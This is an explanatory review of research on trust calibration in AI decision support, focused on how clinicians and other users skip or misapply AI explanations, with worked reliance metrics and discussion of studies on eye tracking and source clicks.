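# Skipping and misapplying AI explanations: two user errors and their effect on trust calibration

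## AI recommendations, their explanations and calibrated trust

AI decision support software recommends a decision and leaves a person to make it. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use these tools. A common argument for keeping a person in charge is that people will catch wrong recommendations. To help them, many tools also show an explanation, which is information about why the system made the recommendation or its level of confidence. Researchers call the aim trust calibration, which means matching one's trust in an AI system to its reliability, ideally case by case.

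In prescription screening, for example, a hospital pharmacist checks that a prescription suits its clinical purpose and the patient's profile and history before the patient gets the drug. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, built a mock-up of an AI tool for this task and tried it with doctors and pharmacists from British cancer departments. For each prescription, the tool showed the patient's profile, a recommendation and an explanation, and the professional decided whether to confirm or reject the recommendation.

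### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the prescription is for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. The patient's last blood test points to weak kidney function, and the tool recommends "reject". The pharmacist then sees one of the five types of explanation that Naiseh and colleagues used.

A local explanation covers only this recommendation. It might be a bar chart showing that the kidney result pushed the tool strongly towards "reject", a second drug that strains the kidneys pushed it the same way, and a normal blood count pushed it slightly towards "confirm". A global explanation describes how the tool works in general, for instance by ranking everything it takes into account, with kidney function and dose near the top and age far down. The pharmacist would see the same ranking with the next patient's prescription.

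A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would flip the result. For example, the recommendation would have been "confirm" if the patient's kidneys had cleared 60 millilitres of blood a minute instead of 42. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as earlier patients on cisplatin with comparable test results whose prescriptions were rejected. The last type, confidence, is the estimated likelihood that the recommendation is right, such as 85%. A percentage alone gives no reason for the recommendation, but it bears more directly than the other four types on whether to follow the tool in this case.

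Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have added forms of explanation that fit this scheme loosely. One is the written rationale, a paragraph on why the prescription should not go ahead. A single rationale can combine several of the older types, with the kidney result as the local reason, a remark that a better result would change the recommendation, and "probably" in place of a percentage.

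Another is a link to a source, here perhaps the hospital's own dosing guideline. Links let users check only part of the output. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), which discusses legal drafting, separates errors that are present in a text, such as an invented court case, from omissions, such as a binding precedent that the model missed. A lawyer can look up the invented case, but nothing on the page points to the missing precedent, so finding it means redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. Similarly, the pharmacist can open the guideline on kidney function, but she has no link to follow for a drug interaction that the model left out.

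The newest form is a plan shown to the user for approval. A model working as an agent, which carries out a task in several steps, may first list the steps it is about to take: fetch the latest kidney result, recalculate the dose, message the prescribing doctor. The user approves or changes the list. The pharmacist is then judging a course of action before it happens rather than a verdict on a prescription, but still has to decide when to say yes.

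### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controls, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in automation*. Their review begins with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

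Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, in this case following or rejecting a recommendation. Intentions and circumstances also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence play a part. A pharmacist who has little trust in the tool may still follow it at the end of a long shift. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted recommendations therefore measure different things, and the experiments should be read with that in mind.

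Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the system's performance produces only a small drop in trust. If a prescription tool is good at doses but poor at drug interactions, a pharmacist whose trust has high functional specificity will rely on it for doses and double-check its output on interactions. If the hospital starts using a drug that was absent from the tool's training data, a pharmacist whose trust has high temporal specificity will trust the tool less for those prescriptions.

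A person's trust can be well calibrated to a system as a whole but badly calibrated to its individual recommendations. A pharmacist may correctly believe that a tool is right four times in five and still not know which recommendations are wrong. For this reason, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) focuses on trust in individual predictions. It points out that displaying a high accuracy figure can raise people's trust without helping them tell which cases deserve it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers often measure trust with one overall rating, detached from how the system performed on the cases the participant saw.

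Calibration also needs a right answer to measure against. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that the concept suits well-defined decisions and that researchers have applied it far beyond them. Their example is a hiker who follows a correct recommendation for the shortest path and gets hurt in a storm because the path has no shelter. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but choosing a safe route depended on more than distance. Screening is a fairly well-defined decision, since an outside medical expert can judge whether a recommendation was right, as one did for Naiseh and colleagues. Deciding whether a frail patient should start chemotherapy at all is much more like the hiker's problem.

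### A hundred prescriptions

Suppose the pharmacist must confirm or reject each of 100 prescriptions. The tool's recommendation is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. The pharmacist follows 76 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones.

Under-reliance means rejecting right recommendations, which the pharmacist does in 4 of 80 cases (5%). Over-reliance means following wrong ones, which the pharmacist does in 14 of 20 cases (70%). Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The pharmacist and the tool together therefore get 76 + 6 = 82 cases right, a joint accuracy of 82%, compared with 80% for the tool alone.

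The pharmacist agreed with the tool in 90 cases out of 100. The table compares the pharmacist with four other users of the same tool and shows why a higher agreement rate isn't a reliable sign of better-placed trust.

| User | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
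| The pharmacist | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% | 82% |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Agrees as often as the pharmacist, in worse-chosen cases | 70 | 20 | 90% | 12.5% | 100% | 70% |
| Follows 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Follows only what is right | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Raising agreement from 90% to 100% lowers accuracy by two points. A user who agrees with the tool 80% of the time can get a perfect score or the worst score in the table. The random follower's agreement rate exactly matches the tool's accuracy, but this does not help the user. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two thirds of the time, people follow two thirds of its recommendations, and joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

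Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. Someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and follows 70% of them at random, will be right 62% of the time with this tool. If that person is persuaded to follow 90%, their accuracy rises to 74%, though their judgement has not improved. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention such as an explanation can look successful because it makes people follow more recommendations, both right and wrong.

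There is no single agreed test for over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several. Under one, reliance is excessive when people accept recommendations more often than the system is right. The pharmacist over-relies by this definition, since she accepts 90% of recommendations and the system is right 80% of the time. Under another, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones. She passes this test because she accepts 70% of the wrong recommendations and 95% of the right ones.

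The counts so far also don't show what the pharmacist would have decided alone. Suppose she had recorded her own decision before seeing each recommendation. For the 20 wrong recommendations, she had already made the same mistake in 9 cases; she disagreed in the other 11 and switched to the tool's answer in 5 of them. For the 80 right ones, she had already agreed in 66 cases; she disagreed in the other 14 and switched in 10 of them. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that reliance has no meaning when the person and the AI agree from the start, so they measure it only over the disagreements. The pharmacist sided with the tool in 15 of her 25 disagreements, a reliance level of 60%.

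They then split the lost accuracy into two parts, which the example can show in simplified form. In 9 cases both the pharmacist and the tool were wrong, so the best score from choosing between their answers is 91. She got 82. Had she sided with the tool in 15 disagreements as before, but picked the best 15, she would have reached 90. One of the nine lost points therefore comes from siding with the tool too often, and the other eight come from doing so in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues use a more forgiving benchmark, an ideal user who works from the information available and could not sort the cases perfectly either.)

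Published rates need careful reading for the same reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. One formula in its appendix counts over-reliance only when the AI's advice turned a correct first answer into a wrong one, and divides that count by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the pharmacist's over-reliance is 5 out of 25, or 20%, whereas the simpler count gave 70% for the same behaviour.

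### What explanations were meant to do

Anything that makes people follow a tool more often tends to reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and a warning that the tool makes mistakes tends to do the reverse. The hope was that explanations could reduce both at once. A sound explanation would persuade a pharmacist to accept a correct recommendation she was about to reject, and a visibly poor explanation would stop her from following a wrong recommendation.

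Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this hope. They reasoned that when a model is unsure, its explanation might have no single factor that stands out, and so might look ambivalent and put the user on guard. Participants recruited online saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people, guessing first, then seeing the AI's output, then giving a final answer. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, so that the model was often unsure.

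The first experiment, with 72 people, tested confidence scores. Without a score, participants switched to the AI at about the same rate regardless of the model's confidence. With a score, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. The scores helped participants calibrate their trust case by case, even when they had to hand the decision over without seeing the AI's answer, but did not make their final answers more accurate. The participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the AI was of little use to participants who had no better answer.

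A second experiment replaced the score with a local explanation, a bar chart showing how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. At every level of confidence, participants who saw the chart switched to the AI's prediction about as often as those who saw no extra information, and accuracy again did not improve. But only nine people saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in a sample that small, so the result does not prove that the explanation had no effect.

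The paper's guesses about the reason have held up better than its sample. A reader could in principle detect an uncertain prediction by adding up the bars and seeing that they nearly cancel out, but people without training may not know to do that. They may instead check whether the longest bar makes sense, and "married" is a sensible reason to predict a higher income whether or not the prediction is certain. The paper also notes that some participants may have ignored the chart. Whether such a chart contains the information needed for calibration is a separate question. The following year, Naiseh and colleagues observed doctors and pharmacists both skipping explanations and misinterpreting them.

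Later experiments have supported this hope in some cases but not in others. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists feature-based explanations, such as the bar chart, and displays of the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in Britain judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions, each with a malignancy score, a reliability score and a heat map of the image. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

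Written rationales produced the most encouraging result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With a rationale written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%.

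When the same researchers tested visual puzzles, rationales did not make people more accurate than the answer alone did. People who read them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a separate experiment on such puzzles, 27 people saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards, and the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. It is hard to say how much of the contrast with the logic questions is due to the task, because the main comparisons had 20 people per group and an older model wrote the rationales for the puzzles than for the logic questions. Even on the logic questions, where rationales worked best, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

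## The two errors: skipping an explanation and misapplying it

Accuracy figures like those for the law school questions do not show whether a participant who accepted a wrong answer ignored the explanation or read it closely and found it convincing. For *Explainable Recommendations and Calibrated Trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2021) watched doctors and pharmacists use the prescription-screening tool to see what they did with its explanations. The paper gives the full account of a study that *Explainable recommendation*, the companion paper by Naiseh and colleagues, only summarises.

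### The think-aloud study

The researchers emailed three British hospitals and recruited 16 doctors and pharmacists who had used clinical decision support software before. They stopped recruiting once new sessions raised no new themes. Every participant worked through the same ten prescriptions for fictional patients. The team wrote these cases with a cancer specialist and made them hard enough to give a professional some reason to consult the explanation. Each of the five types of explanation appeared once with a right recommendation and once with a wrong one, so the tool was wrong half the time.

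Participants said what they were thinking as they made decisions (the think-aloud protocol), while a researcher recorded them and took notes. In an interview afterwards, the researcher asked them to explain the recommendations in their own words, to say why they had done particular things, and to describe what they would have done in their own clinic. Each session took 50 to 60 minutes. To avoid drawing attention to the explanations, the researchers told participants the study was about how medical practitioners use AI tools at work, and described its full purpose only at the end.

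Sixteen people each worked through ten cases, giving 160 interactions with an explanation. The researchers classed 46% of these interactions (73 or 74) as applying the explanation and the other 54% as skipping or misapplying it. These percentages don't measure how many decisions were correct.

Naiseh and colleagues call an error systematic if it occurred with all five types of explanation and across the scenarios, which rules out one or two badly designed screens as the cause. Such an error was widespread but not necessarily frequent. Sixteen people saw each case, so an error could qualify with one lapse per case, or ten in 160. "Systematic" also does not mean that the error pushed decisions in one direction, as it would in statistics. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a review of ten studies, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024)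 describe the rule differently. They say Naiseh's team labelled a participant's trust high or low only if it stayed the same across all five types. That would be a test of individuals, whereas the original rule concerns errors across the whole group.

The team named five causes for each error.

| Skipping | Misapplying |
|---|---|
| Lack of curiosity | Misinterpretation |
| Perceived goal impediment (reading seems to get in the way of finishing the task) | Mistrust of the explanation |
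| Redundant information | Confirmatory search (looking for support for one's first view) |
| Perceived complexity | Rush understanding (believing one understands more than one does) |
| Lack of context (no clear link to the user's own work) | Habit formation |

### Where skipping ends and misapplying begins

Skipping means deciding without reading the explanation thoroughly or at all. Misapplying means engaging with the explanation but drawing a wrong conclusion from it or using it wrongly in the decision.

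The word "thoroughly" makes skipping a broad category. The companion paper mentions one participant who skipped a global explanation and later could not remember it. Another skipped a local and a counterfactual explanation but still remembered their general points, and so must have looked at them. The researchers judged skipping by what they saw and heard, without a threshold such as a minimum reading time. Some participants fell silent when an explanation listed many factors. The researchers took this as a sign of low curiosity, but a person may also go quiet while reading something difficult.

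Some users are hard to classify as either skipping an explanation or misapplying it, such as a pharmacist who has read nine bar charts for cisplatin prescriptions, found kidney function at the top each time, and barely glances at the tenth. Something similar happened quickly in the study, where nobody saw more than two explanations of any one type. Participants gradually lost interest in the details and then overlooked explanations altogether. One remarked that an explanation seemed similar to the previous one.

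Naiseh and colleagues class this behaviour as misapplying, under habit formation, with some reason, because the pharmacist is using a remembered explanation on a patient it does not describe. But the study counted each interaction separately, and she did not read the tenth chart, so that interaction counts as skipping. "Misapplying" fits better if she compared the charts incorrectly, for instance by missing that a drug interaction now had the longest bar.

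A user who reads only the lines that agree with them fits the definitions of both skipping and misapplying, because they have not read the explanation thoroughly and have used part of it badly. The researchers classify this behaviour as misapplying and call it confirmatory search. They classify a participant who usually looked at "the first three or four values" as skipping. Both users read only part of the explanation, but the first chose that part by its content, while the second went by position to save effort. The distinction is reasonable, because picking out the lines that agree with you takes some engagement with what they mean. But it requires the researcher to know why someone stopped reading, which in practice means taking the participant's word for it.

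The researchers count users who read an explanation and disbelieve it as misapplying it, and this is their most doubtful classification. One participant wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had ever checked the explanation, and another wanted to know which hospital's data it covered. But half of the recommendations were wrong, and the explanations were supposed to help people notice the wrong ones. A pharmacist who doubts a poor explanation and rejects a wrong recommendation has used the explanation well. Disbelief fits the definition of misapplying only when the doubt is unfounded or the user concludes too much from it, such as by rejecting a sound recommendation because one detail of the explanation looks odd.

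The line between skipping and misapplying an explanation was uncertain in practice, as the classification of individual remarks shows. *C-XAI* (Naiseh, 2021), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives examples of participants' remarks under each cause. Two participants saw that a global explanation gave blood tests great weight and asked whether they should screen prescriptions on blood results alone. The thesis lists their remarks under misinterpretation, a form of misapplying. A third participant saw a local explanation and worried that most decisions would rest on tumour size. The thesis lists this remark under lack of context, a cause of skipping, although the inference is much the same.

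Another participant, whose remark was also grouped under lack of context, saw a counterfactual explanation in which the recommendation would have been different for a patient aged 50. He called this irrational because nobody can change a patient's age, and said he had expected something like a blood test. He had clearly read and understood the explanation. If he then set it aside, he dismissed it rather than skipped it, and dismissing an explanation doesn't clearly fit either category of error.

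It would be more consistent to ask first whether the user read this explanation closely enough to report what it contained. If not, the error is skipping, whatever the motive. If so, the next question is whether they drew a conclusion that the explanation supports. The glance at the tenth chart would then count as skipping, and the objection about age no longer would. Moving cases from one error to the other would not change the 46% for applying, but counting well-founded doubt as proper use would raise it.

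### Automation bias, misuse and disuse

Researchers on cockpits and control rooms had studied related failures for decades. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes two errors that can result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking other information, or even when other information contradicts it.

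Skitka tested both with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that prompted them to respond to a gauge or a point on the map, and half had only the instruments. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average, although they knew the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

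These errors did not involve explanations. Automation bias also makes users favour the aid's advice, whereas skipping or misapplying an explanation can lead them to reject good advice. A commission error can occur even when the user neither skips nor misapplies the explanation. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting the cisplatin prescription because the patient's kidney clearance is 42. The pharmacist reads and understands this, then rejects the prescription without checking the laboratory record, where a newer result of 75 has just arrived.

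Skitka asked whether people who make commission errors fail to look for other information or see it and discount it. This is a closer parallel to the distinction between skipping and misapplying an explanation, although Skitka was asking about independent evidence such as gauge readings. An explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation, so reading it is a weaker check than reading a gauge.

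The terms misuse and disuse, which Lee and See also use, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by repeated false alarms. Skipping and misapplying normally happen a step earlier and concern what a person does with the explanation rather than with the automation.

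Misuse and disuse are easier to measure than skipping because their rates can be calculated from only people's decisions and the right answers. Counting skipped explanations requires observing whether people read them. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports misuse and disuse rates for its participants, alongside measures of accuracy and trust.

Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation. Skipping and misapplying are both user errors, and the classification has no category equivalent to abuse.

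### How each error can end

A user who makes either error can still make a right or wrong decision. The table gives an invented example of each outcome, though two of the misreadings come from the study.

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decision by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | The tool wrongly recommends "confirm". The explanation shows that it used an old kidney result, but the pharmacist does not read it and confirms. | The tool rightly recommends "reject" because of a drug interaction. The pharmacist knows the dose is fine, does not read about the interaction, and confirms. | The tool rightly recommends "confirm". The pharmacist accepts without reading and would have done so whatever the explanation contained. |
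| Misapplying | The tool shows 44% confidence in a wrong recommendation. The pharmacist takes 44% for a good score and follows it. | The pharmacist sees blood tests at the top of a global ranking, concludes that the tool considers nothing else, and rejects a right recommendation. | The pharmacist misreads the ranking in the same way, but this time the recommendation she rejects is wrong. |

One participant in the study called 44% certainty a good value. The choice was between "confirm" and "reject", so a recommendation with a 44% chance of being right was more likely to be wrong.

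People can also over-rely on a tool simply because it provides explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took explanations as a general signal of competence instead of judging the content of each one. A user who skipped an explanation could still respond this way. The paper also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales written by GPT-4, an older language model, encouraged people to defer to wrong recommendations. Anyone who read such a rationale and took its fluency as evidence was misapplying it. Both errors can lead a user to accept a wrong recommendation, but shortening the explanation might help only the user who skipped it.

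A later study by the team behind the think-aloud sessions also suggests over-reliance. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it compared four types of explanation with none among 41 medical practitioners. Practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. Either error would produce that pattern, as would careful reading of explanations that made wrong recommendations look sensible.

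*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, argues that researchers rarely analyse over-trust and under-trust together. When clinicians reject the AI and outcomes suffer, the usual response is to try to increase trust, but when they accept it and errors follow, the usual response is to examine the algorithm's accuracy. Both responses can fail to address the problem if clinicians are skipping explanations, since neither gives them a reason to read them.

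### Limits of the study

In the think-aloud study, a participant who skipped all ten explanations and accepted every recommendation would have made five right decisions by luck. Naiseh and colleagues do not report how many decisions were wrong or how often skipping or misapplying an explanation led to a wrong one, yet they conclude that users' errors were the main source of the trust calibration errors behind incorrect decisions. To support that claim, they would need to compare how often people decided wrongly after skipping, misapplying and correctly applying an explanation. The study does show that doctors and pharmacists skipped and misapplied explanations, but not how much harm this did.

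The sample was small, and the 160 interactions were not independent because each participant supplied ten. Nine participants who erred every time could account for the entire 54%. The paper does not report how the errors were spread across participants, so the figure is a poor guide to how often clinicians in general would skip or misapply an explanation. Stopping recruitment when themes repeat is a sensible way to identify different kinds of behaviour, but it does not make estimates of their frequency reliable.

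The setting may also have changed what people did. Participants often mentioned steps they would normally take before deciding, such as talking to colleagues or seeing the patient, but the mock-up allowed none of them. No real patient was at risk, which could have made people less careful. But they also had a researcher beside them and no queue of other prescriptions, which could have made them read more than they would at work. It is hard to say which effect was stronger. The researchers also acknowledge that thinking aloud misses some steps, because experienced professionals take them without putting them into words. They used the interviews to fill in what they could.

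The first author did most of the coding, and the others reviewed it in regular meetings. The paper does not report how often two people working separately would have assigned the same label. That figure would have been useful because some similar remarks received different labels. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or moderate to high in all ten studies they reviewed, including the companion paper.

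The two papers also differ on who took part. The full account lists 4 doctors and 12 pharmacists, while the companion paper lists 8 of each. The full account has 10 men and 6 women, while the companion has 8 of each. Only one participant has more than 15 years' experience in the full account, compared with four in the companion. The papers print some of the same remarks under the same participant numbers, so they appear to describe the same sessions, yet P2 is a pharmacist in one and a doctor in the other. These discrepancies rule out using the study to compare doctors with pharmacists, or newer staff with experienced ones, but they don't cast doubt on the remarks themselves.

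## Why users skip explanations

In the think-aloud study, Naiseh's team identified skipping by watching and listening to participants. Other researchers track eye movements or count how often people open the material behind an AI's answer. These methods give more reliable numbers, though a glance or a click doesn't prove someone read an explanation thoroughly.

### Where doctors look

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) gave eye-tracking glasses to 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. Each doctor assessed a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses beside four explanations, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves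 and made some dangerous.

If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, we might expect doctors to look at them more when the advice is bad. The whole AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice, while the explanations drew 94 and 75. The researchers attributed almost all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself. However, the explanations still drew 25% more fixations when the advice was unsafe, and the researchers calculated that the study was too small to tell whether a difference like that was real.

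The doctors also had little to gain from looking harder, because the explanations for any one patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. They still looked at each explanation between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as expected by chance, after adjusting for the space it took up in their view.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, on average. These ratings did not correlate with how much the doctors had looked at each explanation, so users' praise for a tool's explanations in a questionnaire is weak evidence that they read them.

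A related study of 38 intensive-care doctors also reports what they decided. It does not count as independent confirmation, because its fixation counts, about 960 and 700, are so close to the figures above that the 19 doctors were probably among the 38. The doctors said they would stop the AI from automatically giving 83% of the unsafe doses it recommended and 29% of the safe ones. They did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe, nor did they go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient more often. They had chosen their own doses before the AI's appeared, and most of them seem to have recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with their own, which they could do while paying little attention to the explanation.

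How long people look at an explanation is some evidence of whether they read it. In a film recommendation experiment that Wang (2026) reports in *Is explanation the cure?*, people who looked at explanations for longer understood the recommender system better but did not trust it more.

### How often people open sources

Skipping is easiest to study when the explanations are links to sources, because software can log every click. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 online participants hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. In four of the tasks, its answer came with three links to real, relevant pages.

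Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of those tasks. Of the participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time. Those 45, about 15% of the sample, accounted for more than half of the tasks in which someone opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

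The same researchers had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and that group had a click rate of 63.8%. The tasks differed, and the researchers had suggested asking ChatGPT for sources in one part of the session, but they also warned that thinking aloud can change how people behave. This somewhat supports the suspicion that Naiseh's participants read more in front of a researcher than they would at work.

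Other studies found lower rates. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear on some of its search pages, had the lowest rate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used search pages collected in April 2025 and found that only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. Many searches are for trivial facts, such as when a shop closes, which people have little reason to check.

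Surveys differ on how often users verify AI answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least once a month, and 94.7% said they verified its answers some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content. The gap probably depends largely on how the question was asked, since a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they check some of the time. A log of source clicks would also miss some checking, because the most common method in the survey by Warren and colleagues was to look up more information online.

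### What a click leaves out

Experience can change how often users click on evidence. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, an AI research assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. One of Asta's tools writes reports on the scientific literature, and clicking a citation opens supporting excerpts from the cited paper. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first.

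This is a relative rise, so a rate of 10% would become 12.7%. Some of the rise may have occurred because the researchers who care most about evidence were the most likely to reach a fourth query. Still, it suggests that people do not always check less as they get used to a tool. Asta may be a favourable case for checking. Its cards are quick to check because they open beside the claim they support, and its users often need the citation for their own work.

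In Asta's other tool, which finds papers, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues think experienced users were getting what they needed from the summaries in the list. If so, the drop was a sign that people were using the tool well.

Frequent clicks are just as ambiguous. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 human resources employees and job seekers a dashboard that showed whether a job-matching algorithm treated different groups fairly. Hovering over a fairness measure brought up a one-sentence explanation, and clicking on it opened a detailed graph. The number of hovers and clicks did not predict how well people scored on a test of whether they understood the measures. Someone may hover out of curiosity or because they are lost, and the log looks the same in both cases.

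Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most, and time spent on the task was the best predictor of success. Participants' opinions about the dashboard were as unreliable as the doctors' ratings. Seven people said that a graph of possible causes had helped them most, but only two of the seven had used it for its intended task.

If an explanation is hidden behind a button, a log could show that the pharmacist never opened it, which would be good evidence that she skipped it. If the explanation is already on the screen, the log doesn't show whether she read it. If she opens it and closes it two seconds later, she is still logged as having read it.

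### Reading as an obstacle to the task

Clicks and eye movements also do not show why people skip explanations. The best source on their reasons is still what the doctors and pharmacists told Naiseh's team, which based its five causes on those accounts.

Perceived goal impediment is the most important cause in busy workplaces. Naiseh and colleagues saw several participants skip the explanations and concentrate on getting through the prescriptions. One participant liked the explanations but doubted they would work in practice, because "doctors and pharmacists are too busy to validate each decision with an explanation". Another could not see how they would fit into everyday screening.

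Time pressure is the obvious reason users skip explanations. If each explanation takes 40 seconds to read, a pharmacist screening 60 prescriptions would need 40 minutes to read them all. Warren and colleagues interviewed a chatbot user who said she would click on sources, but probably not when she was in a rush, because checking the information was extra work.

Time pressure cannot fully explain why users skip explanations, though. The participants in the think-aloud study had no queue of patients, and the remarks about busy clinics were predictions about work. Naiseh and colleagues therefore also draw on reversal theory, a psychological theory that people switch between a serious state, focused on reaching a goal, and a playful one, in which they enjoy an activity for its own sake. A pharmacist trying out the tool on a quiet afternoon might find a bar chart interesting, but might see the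 same chart as an obstacle when she is halfway through a list of prescriptions.

This theory implies that serious work may put people in the state of mind in which they least welcome extra information, yet hospitals want explanations because prescribing decisions are serious. On the other hand, 38.9% of the people Warren and colleagues surveyed said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. Both can be true if the effect depends on which goal the person is serious about. An explanation obstructs someone who is trying to clear the queue, but it may help someone who is trying to get this prescription right. Most pharmacists have both goals, and the hospital's targets and staffing will influence which one takes priority. Naiseh and colleagues did not measure participants' state of mind, so this remains a plausible interpretation of the participants' remarks.

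The researchers also suggest that users skip explanations out of reactance, the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. They take the idea from research on why people avoid online advertisements. Because an explanation is an argument for a recommendation, a professional who feels pushed towards "reject" might ignore it to protect her independence.

There is little evidence for reactance here. The quoted remarks concern time and practicality, and nobody had to read the explanations. An explanation that users can ignore takes away very little freedom, so reactance seems more likely when an interface forces them to wait. A shorter explanation should help if the pharmacist is short of time, but it may not if she feels pressured and the explanation is just as insistent. Naiseh and colleagues propose warning users about the risks of skipping, in the hope that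 fear of regret will make them read. Such a warning could persuade someone who underestimates the risk, but it could also annoy someone who already feels pressured.

### Nothing new, too long or beside the point

The other four causes concern the explanation's content and length more than the user's workload. Lack of curiosity is the broadest. One participant admitted having no real interest in the explanation and said, "I did not feel that could add something new to me". Naiseh and colleagues point out that people are selective about what they want explained, and are more likely to want an explanation when a recommendation surprises them.

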